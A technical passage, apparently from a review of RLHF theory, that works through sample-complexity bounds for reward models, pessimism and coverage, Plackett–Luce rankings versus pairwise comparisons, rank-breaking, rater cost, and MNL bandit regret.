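Reward models have far fewer comparisons per item than these theorems require. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ comparisons. The reward model therefore has to rely on features that responses share.

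Zhu and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough when the reward is linear in $d$ known features. They assume that the feature vector $\phi$ has length at most $L$ and the true parameter $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$. With $z_t$ for the feature difference in the $t$-th comparison, let

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t z_t^\top.$$

The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

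$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, T} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ is the information in the most lopsided comparison the assumptions allow. (The lemma as published has $LB$ in place of $2LB$, but the proof uses $2LB$, which is correct because two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$.)

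The norm on the left weights errors by the data. For any vector $w$,

$$\|w\|_\Sigma^2 = w^\top \Sigma\, w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot z_t)^2.$$

If $w$ is the error $\hat\theta - \theta^*$, then $w \cdot z_t$ is the error in the predicted utility gap for the $t$-th pair. So the theorem limits the typical error over the pairs that raters compared. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the expression well behaved when the differences $z_t$ don't span the whole space, and it can be zero when they do.

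The number of responses doesn't appear in the bound. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many. If every response has its own feature, then $d = N$ and the result is essentially the same as Shah and colleagues'.

Because raters choose at random, the log-likelihood has a slope of order $\sqrt{d/T}$ at $\theta^*$. Its curvature along any direction in the data is at least $\gamma$, so its peak is at most about the slope divided by $\gamma$ away from $\theta^*$. This bound is more cautious than necessary because the proof takes the curvature from the most lopsided comparison possible but allows for as much noise as any comparison could have. Lopsided comparisons also have little noise, since their outcomes are nearly certain. If the largest gap is 4, the bound requires 200 times as many comparisons as at a gap of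 0, while the Fisher information implies 14 times as many.

### Coverage and pessimism

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs that raters compared and still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses. To make it concrete, suppose that the first feature marks a made-up source and has a true weight of −1, while the second marks a friendly tone and has a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature is zero for all four responses.)

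| Response | Made-up source | Friendly | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Raters compare responses 1 and 2 many times, but compare 2 and 3 only once. The repeated comparisons measure the value of a friendly tone. Only the single comparison provides information about made-up sources, and the rater picks the response with the made-up source with probability 0.27. If that happens and there is plenty of data on the other pair, maximum likelihood assigns made-up sources a positive weight. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then chooses response 1 or 2 instead of 4 and loses at least one unit of utility. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $T$ greater than 1.

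The weighted norm hides the problem because it averages over $T$ comparisons, and only one of them is between 2 and 3. The policy's choice depends entirely on that comparison, but a large error on it adds almost nothing to the average.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They take the set $\Theta$ of all parameters that lie within the error bound around $\hat\theta$, score each policy by the worst expected reward that any of these parameters gives it, and choose the policy with the best score:

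$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta \cdot (\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v)\big].$$

The fixed vector $v$ is a reference point. Comparisons measure only differences between rewards, so a response's reward can be very uncertain even when its advantage over a familiar response is well known. A feature vector that is common in the data is a good choice for $v$.

If $\varepsilon_T$ stands for the right-hand side of the earlier bound and $\pi^*$ for the best policy, then the suboptimality gap of $\hat\pi$, meaning the expected utility lost by using it instead of $\pi^*$, is at most a constant times

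$$\varepsilon_T \cdot \big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\; \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x)) - v]\big\|.$$

The second factor measures coverage. It is small if raters often compared responses that differ in the same direction as the best policy's responses differ from the reference. The bound doesn't require good coverage of any other policy. With high probability the true parameter lies in $\Theta$, so the true value of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, because $\hat\pi$ maximises it. The best policy's pessimistic score falls short of its true value only by the uncertainty about that policy.

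In the example, response 3 is the reference. Response 4 differs from it only in tone, which the raters judged $T-1$ times, so its penalty shrinks as $T$ grows. Responses 1 and 2 contain a made-up source, unlike response 3. Only one rater judged that difference, and only once, so their penalty stays large whatever that rater chose. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

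No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. For coverage $\Lambda$, Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/T}$. But these problems all have $B = 1$, so they don't show whether the exponential factor is necessary.

Searching over a confidence set is hard when the reward model is a large network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in RLHF as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to the responses that the data cover. But the penalty is the same for moving toward responses that raters have compared thoroughly as for moving toward equally unlikely responses that no rater has seen. A developer who can still collect data can instead ask raters about the pairs whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover worst. In the example, the next question would be about responses 2 and 3.

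### Is the exponential factor inherent?

Whether the exponential factor can be avoided depends on what the developer wants to know and who chooses the pairs. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimating the utilities themselves grows without limit as their allowed range widens. If one item is far better than all the others, it wins every comparison in any realistic sample, so nobody can tell whether its lead is 10 or 20.

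Items of intermediate quality make large gaps much easier to measure. If two responses are 8 units apart, the better one will win all 100 of 100 direct comparisons about 97% of the time. With three responses in between, spaced 2 units apart, the same 100 comparisons divided equally among the four adjacent pairs measure the whole gap with a standard error of about 1.2 units.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, apply a similar idea to training a policy. They study online RLHF, in which raters judge new responses during training. In all earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of comparisons required grew exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the width of the range of rewards, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to the choice of opponent,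 the response that each new response is compared with. Suppose a candidate response has reward 5 and the best one has reward 8. Against an opponent with reward 0, the candidate wins 99.3% of the time and the best response wins 99.97%. Each would need about 700 comparisons for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Against an opponent with reward 5, they win 50% and 95% of the time, and about six comparisons of each are enough.

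Their algorithm therefore improves the opponent in stages. In each stage the current policy writes one response and a fixed opponent writes the other. The training objective also contains a bonus that favours policies that might beat the opponent often. At the end of the stage, the policy becomes the next opponent. Even against a weak opponent, a policy that wins nearly as often as the best policy must be better than the opponent by some constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ stages are enough to produce a strong one. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

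$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. So the exponential factor isn't inherent in finding a good policy when the developer can choose new pairs. It remains in fixed datasets whose comparisons all pit strong responses against a much weaker one, because those choices contain too little information for any method to rank the strong responses.

The theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, but under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the log-odds are linear instead. An appendix extends the result to more general models. The seventh power is also large, reaching ten million at $R_{\max} = 10$, while $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

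The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 40.1%, compared with 36.1% for repeated DPO and 38.2% for an earlier exploration method. The gains are modest but consistent with the theory.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) avoids this issue by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the information in a comparison never falls below about 0.2 and the exponential factor becomes a constant. But under the Bradley–Terry model, this assumption means that the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, InstructGPT's raters would exceed that limit even on an average pair.

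### When the whole network learns

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem treats the features as known and fixed, as if developers trained only the last layer of the reward model. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too. For rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. It includes a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change and doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. They leave open whether anyone could remove this term.

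Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a bound that does go to zero. They assume only that the true reward is a smooth function of the input, with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly the number of derivatives it has), and they fit a fully connected network by maximum likelihood. Leaving out logarithms, the squared error in the reward shrinks as

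$$T^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of the input. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$ the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons.

The suboptimality gap can shrink much more slowly than this, depending on how clear the raters' preferences are. Luo and colleagues assume that on most prompts the best response beats each rival with a probability well above 1/2. In the clearest case the gap shrinks at the same rate as the squared error, because small errors in the reward don't change which response comes first. Without this assumption the exponent is only a third as large, and halving the gap in this example takes about two million times as many comparisons. Large utility gaps thus make it easier to choose the best response but harder to measure how much better it is. The second effect also appears in this theorem, because the bound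 is divided by a constant equal to the information at the largest possible gap.

The researchers' simulations used ten-dimensional inputs, two possible actions and 16,384 training comparisons. As the networks grew, the loss first fell and then rose, but a wide range of sizes did about equally well. The loss increased when the researchers replaced some of the choice probabilities with values close to 1/2.

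This result doesn't carry over easily to language models. Luo and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of actions that is the same for every prompt, with enough comparisons to connect them all, whereas a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses. The dimension is a bigger obstacle, because language models represent a text with thousands of numbers. At $d = 4{,}000$, the exponent is so close to zero that no practical number of comparisons would make a difference. If reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, the rewards must be simpler than smoothness alone implies. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text may lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

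Sun and colleagues prove a related bound for a small network trained on fixed embeddings, the vectors a pretrained model computes from a text. The bound applies to the predicted choice probabilities rather than the policy, and it requires training to come close to the best possible fit. It too weakens as the dimension of the embeddings grows. Neither theorem covers fine-tuning a whole pretrained model.

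To use pessimism, a developer has to know where the reward model is uncertain, not just its error rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why this uncertainty is harder to estimate for rewards than for a fixed list of items. A language model can write many answers to one prompt, and which answers raters compare depends on the prompts, the policy and the annotation process.

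Some reward models now attach an upper and a lower confidence bound to every reward, and *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for building and evaluating them. A developer could train the policy on the lower bounds. Each response would then get its own worst case, which is even more cautious than Zhu and colleagues' method of finding one parameter that is worst for the policy as a whole. This works only if the bounds contain the true reward as often as they should. Raters never reveal the true reward, so *RewardUQ* judges the bounds by the choice probabilities they imply. With one judgement per pair, developers can check these probabilities only on average over many pairs, so they could miss errors in the bounds for the rare responses that a policy learns to exploit.

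## Does ranking more responses at once teach more than comparing pairs?

A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Showing raters longer lists does give developers more data, but under Luce's model a full ranking is worth only several separate comparisons, far fewer than it contains. If the responses are about equally good, naming only the best one is worth less than two comparisons.

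### The information in a winner and in a ranking

Suppose all $K$ responses have the same utility, so a rater picks each with probability $1/K$. As with pairs, the Fisher information that one choice carries about a response's utility is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the rater picks it. Adding this up over the $K$ responses gives the trace of the information matrix:

$$K \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

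This is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a choice among four, and it stays below 1 however long the list is.

A Plackett–Luce ranking is a series of such choices, first among $K$ responses, then among $K-1$, and so on down to two. A choice among $j$ responses contributes $1-1/j$, so the whole ranking contributes

$$\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{j}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K.$$

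For four responses this comes to 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.92. Six separate comparisons would contribute 3. The ranking contributes less because the same noise affects several of its pairs. If the rater happens to overrate D, for example, D may beat all of A, B and C.

Dividing by 0.5 converts these totals into the equivalent number of separate comparisons between random pairs of the same responses.

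| Responses shown | Worth of naming the winner | Worth of a full ranking | Pairs in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 36 |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of $K$, but the worth of the ranking grows only in proportion to $K$.

### Finding the best of many responses

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied a learner that looks for a near-best item among $N$ by choosing $K$ of them at a time. An item counts as near-best if it would beat the true best with probability above $1/2-\varepsilon$, and the learner must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. If raters name only the winner, every method needs at least order

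$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

queries on some problems, whatever $K$ is. In the problem that proves this, one item is slightly better than $N-1$ equal rivals, so the utilities are almost the same and the calculation above gives a rough explanation. Measuring $N$ utilities to within about $\varepsilon$ takes a total information of order $N/\varepsilon^2$, and naming one winner supplies less than 1.

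Their simplest algorithm shows why larger sets lose their advantage. It groups the current champion with $K-1$ new items and queries the winner of that group $(2K/\varepsilon^2)\log(2N/\delta)$ times. A challenger that clearly beats the champion replaces it. Larger groups mean fewer groups, about $N/(K-1)$. But when the items are close, each wins only about one time in $K$, so the number of queries per group must grow in proportion to $K$, which cancels the savings from having fewer groups.

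If raters instead rank the top $m$ items in each set, the lower bound falls by a factor of $m$, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors. The information calculation is consistent with this, since the first $m$ choices in a ranking contribute slightly less than $m$ in total.

With winner feedback, larger sets help more when one item stands out. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1, and let $\Theta$ be the sum of the $K$ largest weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries their algorithm needs to find the best item is proportional to $\Theta/K$. If all the weights are close to 1, this ratio is about 1 for every $K$. If the other items have weights of 0.01, the ratio is 0.505 for pairs and 0.109 for sets of ten, so sets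 of ten need about a fifth as many queries as pairs, because the best item wins almost every time and each win counts against nine rivals.

InstructGPT's raters seem to fall between these extremes, since their rate of agreement suggests odds of roughly five to one on the favoured response. If one response has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.2, $\Theta/K$ falls from 0.6 for pairs to 0.4 for sets of four, which saves a third of the queries. But a reward model also has to learn how the losing responses compare with one another, and when one response wins most of the time, its wins give little information about that.

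### Why earlier bounds grew worse with K

For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, theorists long had bounds that got worse as the number of ranked responses, $K$, grew. Zhu and colleagues extended their pairwise bound to full rankings, but its main term gained a factor of $K^2$. Going from two responses to four makes that term four times larger, although the rankings carry nearly four times as much information. They say the bound is probably loose in $K$. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list two later bounds that grow with the cube of $K$. Yet when they ran the algorithm behind one of these bounds, its loss fell as $K$ grew.

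Proofs like these can easily fail to show the benefit of a longer ranking. Zhu and colleagues' bound measures the error on a typical pair, so having more pairs in each ranking doesn't lower it. The pairs also share noise, so a proof can't treat them as independent. If it adds up worst-case bounds on the noise in each term, the total grows quickly with $K$, even though much of the noise would cancel.

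Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extract independent comparisons from a ranking by using pairs that share no responses. In a Plackett–Luce ranking of A, B, C and D, the order of A and B depends only on the noise in A and B, and the order of C and D depends only on the noise in C and D, so the two comparisons are independent. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K/2$ such pairs (rounded down), so proofs for pairwise comparisons carry over, and the number of queries needed falls in proportion to $K$ as long as $K$ is small.

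To measure the gap between A and B, their algorithm puts $K/2$ copies of each on the same list. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently and warn that the benefit may be an artifact of the Plackett–Luce model. The argument is more plausible when the list contains $K/2$ different pairs, but it still requires that having just read A and B doesn't affect how the rater judges C and D.

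### Choosing which responses to rank

Lee and colleagues present their theorem as the first in preference-based reinforcement learning to show that ranking larger sets improves sample efficiency. Wang, Liu and Jin had already proved a saving, but their result relied on sets containing copies of the same response. Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses rankings of different responses, which it selects by how informative their ranking would be.

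In each round the learner receives a random prompt $x$ and can choose up to $K$ of $N$ possible responses for a rater to rank. After $T$ rounds it outputs a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward at every prompt. The algorithm, M-AUPO, is short for "Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization". It keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$ and a matrix $H$ that adds up the information from all earlier rankings. For two responses $a$ and $b$ with feature difference $z_{ab}$, the norm $\|z_{ab}\|_{H^{-1}}$ is roughly the standard error of the estimated gap between them. In the simpler version of the algorithm, a set $S$ has the score

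$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\{a,b\} \subset S} p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\,\|z_{ab}\|^2_{H^{-1}},$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the current estimate of the chance that $a$ beats $b$. A pair therefore adds most to the score if its gap is uncertain and a comparison would be informative, which rules out pairs with a foregone conclusion.

The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair. It then keeps adding the response that raises the score most, until it has $K$ responses or every remaining one would lower the score. If each pair contributes 1 to the sum, the score is 1/2 for two responses, 1 for three and 3/2 for four, so the set keeps growing. A third response whose features lie halfway between those of the first two would leave the score at 1/2 if all three had similar rewards. An exact copy of one of the first two would raise it to 2/3, because under Plackett–Luce even a copy has its own noise.

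In simulations with 100 possible responses, M-AUPO selected as many responses to rank as it was allowed when the limit $K$ was 10 or less. When the limit was 50, it selected about 20. On a dataset with seven answers per question, it selected fewer than five on average when the limit was seven.

If $|S_t|$ is the number of responses that the rater ranks in round $t$, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

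$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|S_t|}} \;+\; \frac{d^2 e^{6B}}{T},$$

up to logarithms and powers of $B$. When every set has $K$ responses, the leading term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, so ranking eight responses instead of two halves it. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$.

The two results differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so they don't settle whether the number of rankings needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $1/K$ or $1/K^2$. The information calculation supports $1/K$. The theorem assumes feature vectors of length at most 1, so each of the $K-1$ choices in a ranking adds at most 1 to the total information about $\theta$, and the whole ranking adds at most $K-1$.

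### How the exponential factor leaves the leading term

Lee and colleagues keep the factor exponential in $B$ out of the leading term by splitting the rounds into two groups. The split exists only in the proof, so the algorithm runs without it.

A round belongs to the warm-up if the gap between some two responses to its prompt is still very uncertain. In every other round, the estimated gap between any two responses is within 1 of the true gap, with high probability. The final policy picks a response whose estimated reward is at least as high as the best response's, so the true gap between the two is at most 1. A comparison between responses that close has an information of at least 0.197, whatever $B$ is. The proof therefore has only a constant where earlier ones had $e^B$. This step uses a confidence bound from research on MNL bandits, in which a learner repeatedly offers people sets of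 options.

The exponential factor remains in the number of warm-up rounds, because lopsided comparisons reduce uncertainty slowly. The loss from these rounds grows with $T$ only through logarithms, so its average over all rounds shrinks like $1/T$, while the leading term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The leading term eventually dominates, but with $d = 10$, $K = 4$ and $B = 1$, and leaving out constants, the two terms don't become equal until about 65 million rankings. Below that, the warm-up term is larger, and it doesn't improve with $K$. Chen and colleagues' method of improving the opponent in stages removes the exponential factor from the whole bound, but only for pairs.

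### Experiments with a simulated rater

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on artificial data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 responses per prompt. The loss fell steadily as $K$ rose from 2 to 10. The table gives the loss after 200 rounds when the algorithms could rank five responses at a time and split each ranking into pairs to fit their models.

| How the algorithm chose responses | Loss |
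|---|---|
| Current best response and one random response (always a pair) | 0.13 |
| Five random responses | 0.07 |
| Five responses chosen by M-AUPO | 0.02 |

Ranking five random responses nearly halved the loss compared with pairs, and choosing them well reduced it much further.

They then used 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per prompt, and Nectar, which has seven. The features were 2,048 numbers that a small language model computed from each prompt and answer. With up to seven answers per ranking, the loss again fell as $K$ grew. With three answers per ranking, M-AUPO's loss on TREC-DL after 20,000 rounds was 0.22, compared with 0.29 for random sets and 0.33 for pairs. The differences were smaller on Nectar, where the loss was 0.17 for M-AUPO and 0.21 for both alternatives.

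In these experiments, an existing reward model built on Mistral-7B, rather than people, supplied both the rankings and the "true" rewards used to measure the loss. Fatigue could make a person's rankings less reliable as the lists get longer, but it doesn't affect the model's. The experiments also compare results by number of rounds, so ranking seven answers counts as one round, just as comparing two does. The results show that the algorithm can use longer rankings if they are as good as the theory assumes, but not whether longer rankings are a good use of a human rater's time.

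### Which ways of splitting a ranking are safe?

Developers who split rankings into pairs (rank-breaking) don't have to keep every pair. Whether the method is consistent depends on which pairs they keep. With a consistent method, the fitted utilities approach the true ones, up to a shift, as the number of rankings grows.

With the weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the six rankings have these probabilities, in units of 1/105: ABC 40, ACB 20, BAC 24, BCA 6, CAB 10 and CBA 5. From these we can work out how often each response beats another among the pairs the developer keeps.

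| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over B | Odds of A over C | Odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All pairs | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| First place against each of the others | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neighbours only | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Each of the others against last place | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| First place against last place | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |

Keeping all pairs is safe because a Plackett–Luce ranking puts one response above another as often as a direct comparison between the two would. Keeping only the winner's pairs is safe because of IIA. Among the rankings that either A or C wins, A wins four times as often as C, whatever else is in the set. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms use this property to get pairwise estimates from winners. The same argument applies at every later stage of the ranking, so a developer can safely pair the response in any place with every response below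 it.

The other three ways of splitting are inconsistent because they use the rest of the ranking to decide which pairs to keep. A and C are neighbours unless B comes between them, and B comes between them more often with A first and C last than the other way round. Dropping those rankings therefore removes many of A's wins and makes the gap look too small. Keeping only the first and last responses makes the gap look too large, so a developer who trains on the best and worst of several responses as if they were an ordinary pair will overestimate the differences in reward, and more data will not correct this.

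Raters sometimes sort responses into good and bad without ranking them within each group. *Mult-DPO*, by Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), handles such data from recommender systems. With two good responses and one bad one, pairing each good response with the bad one produces the "last place" row of the table, so splitting into pairs is inconsistent here too. The exact Plackett–Luce likelihood adds the probabilities of every possible order of the good responses. If A and B are good and C is bad, those orders are ABC and BAC, but with ten good responses there are 3.6 million. A shorter formula needs about a thousand terms for ten good responses, but that number still doubles with each additional one. *Mult-DPO* therefore replaces the exact likelihood with a simpler expression that is never larger than it.

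### What splitting costs

InstructGPT's developers kept all pairs from each ranking, which gives a consistent estimate. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with many rankings, this estimate has a larger variance than one from fitting the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood gave a smaller error, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

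At equal utilities we can calculate how much is lost. In a random ranking of $K$ responses, the number of rivals that a given response beats has a variance of $(K^2-1)/12$. In $K-1$ separate comparisons it would have a variance of $(K-1)/4$. The ranking's variance is larger by a factor of $(K+1)/3$, so its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs are worth only

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

separate comparisons. This is 3.6 for a ranking of four and 10.8 for a ranking of nine, compared with 3.8 and 12.3 for the full likelihood. So for rankings of the lengths that InstructGPT used, splitting wastes between about 6% and 12% of the information.

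Treating the split pairs as independent does more harm to estimates of uncertainty. It makes standard errors too small by a factor of 1.3 for rankings of four responses and 1.8 for rankings of nine. A pessimistic policy based on those standard errors would not be cautious enough.

InstructGPT's developers also averaged the loss over the pairs in each ranking. This gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, even though the ranking of nine carries three times as much information by the formula above. Equal weights keep the estimates consistent but make them less precise than they could be.

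Lee and colleagues found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. On the artificial data with five responses per ranking, M-AUPO's loss was 0.02 with split pairs and 0.04 with the full likelihood. This doesn't contradict the calculation. M-AUPO has to average over the possible rankings to choose a set under the full likelihood, and they approximated this average with five random samples. With split pairs they could calculate the score exactly. Splitting was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds instead of 6.9 for 200 rounds with $K = 10$.

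In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna rank sets of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far it had progressed in its task. They fitted reward models to the full rankings, to pairs split from those rankings, and to separate pairwise judgements. In two of the three tasks, one of the ranking methods had the highest average success rate among the methods that learned from preferences. In every task, the full likelihood did about as well as the other methods or better for at least one ranking length. But picking the best of three lengths after the fact favours rankings, so this is weak evidence that they teach more.

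### What a ranking costs the rater

Katkuri and colleagues point out that a model can rank several outcomes in one query without tiring, whereas people may find it hard to rank outcomes that differ only slightly. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, a limit that InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded. Neither group reports how long raters take to rank responses or how consistent their rankings are. We can still use the figures for equal utilities to calculate how much extra time or noise would cancel the benefit of ranking more responses.

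If raters spend most of their time reading, rankings yield more information for that time than comparisons do. A comparison requires reading two responses, so each response yields half a comparison's worth of information. A ranking of four yields 0.96 per response, and a ranking of nine yields 1.37. Naming the best of four yields only 0.38, less than a comparison. But it yields more for the time spent if the prompt takes more than twice as long to read as a response, because the rater reads the prompt only once. That could easily be true when the task is to summarize a long article.

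The result reverses if raters spend most of their time deciding. Sorting four responses by comparing two at a time may take five comparisons, even with the best procedure, and sorting nine may take 19. The rankings teach only as much as 3.8 and 12.3 separate comparisons, so raters would teach more by spending the same effort on separate pairs.

Extra noise can also cancel the benefit of ranking more responses. Multiplying the spread of a rater's noise by $s$ divides the information by $s^2$. When reading takes most of the time, a ranking of four loses its advantage over pairs if ranking makes the noise about 40% larger, and a ranking of nine loses it at about 65%. The fitted reward gaps would also shrink by a factor of $s$, so a developer who mixed pairs and rankings would need to estimate a separate scale for each.

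Noise may also vary within a ranking. Plackett–Luce assumes that raters choose between the last two responses as carefully as they choose the first, but they might think hard about the winner and rush through the rest. Developers can check for this by fitting one model to the first-place choices and another to the later choices. If Plackett–Luce is right, both will give the same utility gaps, apart from sampling error. If the later choices give smaller gaps, the raters were probably less careful lower down the list, and giving those choices their own noise scale would keep them from distorting the rewards.

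## Do regret bounds for MNL bandits apply to preference training?

Researchers in retail and online advertising use Luce's model to decide which products to show customers, a problem they call the MNL bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees results only for the options it chose. The theory of MNL bandits is more complete than that of RLHF, with upper and lower regret bounds that nearly match. Both use the same choice formula, so MNL bandit methods for measuring uncertainty also work for preference data. The regret rates mostly don't carry over, because they measure lost sales.

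### The seller's problem

A seller has $N$ products and can show each customer up to $K$ of them. Product $i$ has an unknown weight $v_i$ and earns a known revenue $r_i$, between 0 and 1, if the customer buys it. The customer buys one product or nothing. Buying nothing is always possible, has weight 1 and earns no revenue. If $V(S)$ is the total weight of the products in a set $S$, the expected revenue from showing that set is

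$$R(S) = \frac{1}{1+V(S)} \sum_{i \in S} r_i v_i.$$

If $S^*$ is the best set and $S_t$ is the set that the seller shows to customer $t$, the regret after $T$ customers is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(S^*) - R(S_t)\big).$$

Showing more products can reduce expected revenue. Suppose product A, product B and buying nothing each have weight 1, and a sale of A earns 1 while a sale of B earns 0.4. Showing A alone earns 0.5 per customer, while showing both earns 1.4/3, or about 0.47, because some customers who would have bought A buy B instead. Adding a product raises expected revenue only if it earns more per sale than the current set earns per customer. If B also earned 1, showing both would raise expected revenue from 0.5 to about 0.67.

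### Learning by optimism

The seller has to learn the weights while selling. Showing only the products that have sold well so far could mean missing better ones, but testing every product thoroughly loses sales. Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017), in *MNL-Bandit*, balance the two by assuming that each product is as popular as the data plausibly allow. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Show the same set to one customer after another until someone buys nothing.
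2. Count how often customers bought each product during this run. A product's average count over all the runs that included it is the estimate of its weight.
3. Add a margin to each estimate to get an upper bound on the weight. The margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs that included the product.
4. Find the set that would earn most if every weight equalled its upper bound, and show that set next.

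The second step relies on IIA. Among customers who buy either A or nothing, each buys A with probability $v_A/(1+v_A)$ and nothing with probability $1/(1+v_A)$, whatever else is on display. The average number of sales of A before the first customer who buys nothing is therefore $v_A$.

If the upper bounds are correct, the chosen set's optimistic revenue is at least the true revenue of the best set. (Raising B's weight in the example would lower the revenue of A and B together, but it can't lower the revenue of the best set, because the seller can leave B out.) So the expected loss on each customer is at most the chosen set's optimistic revenue minus its true revenue. This difference comes only from errors in the weights of the products shown, and showing those products reduces the errors. Adding up the losses gives a regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 times as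 many customers, total regret is ten times as large and the average loss per customer is a tenth as large.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{NT/K}$ on some problems. They report that Chen and Wang later raised this lower bound to $\sqrt{NT}$, which matches the algorithm's regret bound.

In *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, Saha and Gaillard (2024) object that customers may get annoyed if they keep seeing the same set of products. They also criticise the main proof's assumption that no product is more popular than buying nothing. Their algorithm can change the set after every customer. To estimate a product's weight, it uses only the customers who saw that product and bought either it or nothing. It achieves the same $\sqrt{NT}$ rate without the assumption.

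### Why larger sets help only when payoffs are equal

A seller with many products can describe each by $d$ features $x_i$ and set $v_i = \exp(\theta \cdot x_i)$, as in a linear reward model. Lee and Oh (2024) proved upper and lower bounds for this case in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, and the bounds match up to logarithmic factors. Regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/K}$ if all products earn the same, and $d\sqrt{T}$ if they don't. In their simulations with 100 products, five features and 3,000 customers, regret fell as $K$ rose from 5 to 15 when payoffs were equal, but showed no such trend when payoffs were random.

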